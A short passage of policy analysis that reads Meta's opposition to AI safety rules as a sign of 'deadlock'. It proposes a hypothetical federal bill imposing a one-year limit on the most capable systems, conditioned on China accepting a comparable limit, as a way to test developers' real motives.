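Meta's record fits deadlock best. A developer that resists a cheap safety rule will usually resist a costly one too, though not always, because the cheap rule may be pointless while the costly one does some good. Meta may also be objecting to state and European regulators in particular.

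A federal bill could distinguish between these explanations better than another state bill. Suppose the Congress that meets in January 2027 considered a one-year limit on the most capable systems, with the same audits for every American developer. A company could no longer object that it faced a patchwork of state laws or that its American rivals were exempt. It could still object that China was not bound, unless the bill took effect only once China accepted a comparable limit. A developer that still lobbied against such a bill would probably be in deadlock over a one-year slowdown, unless it could point to a serious fault in the drafting or a good reason to think China would cheat.
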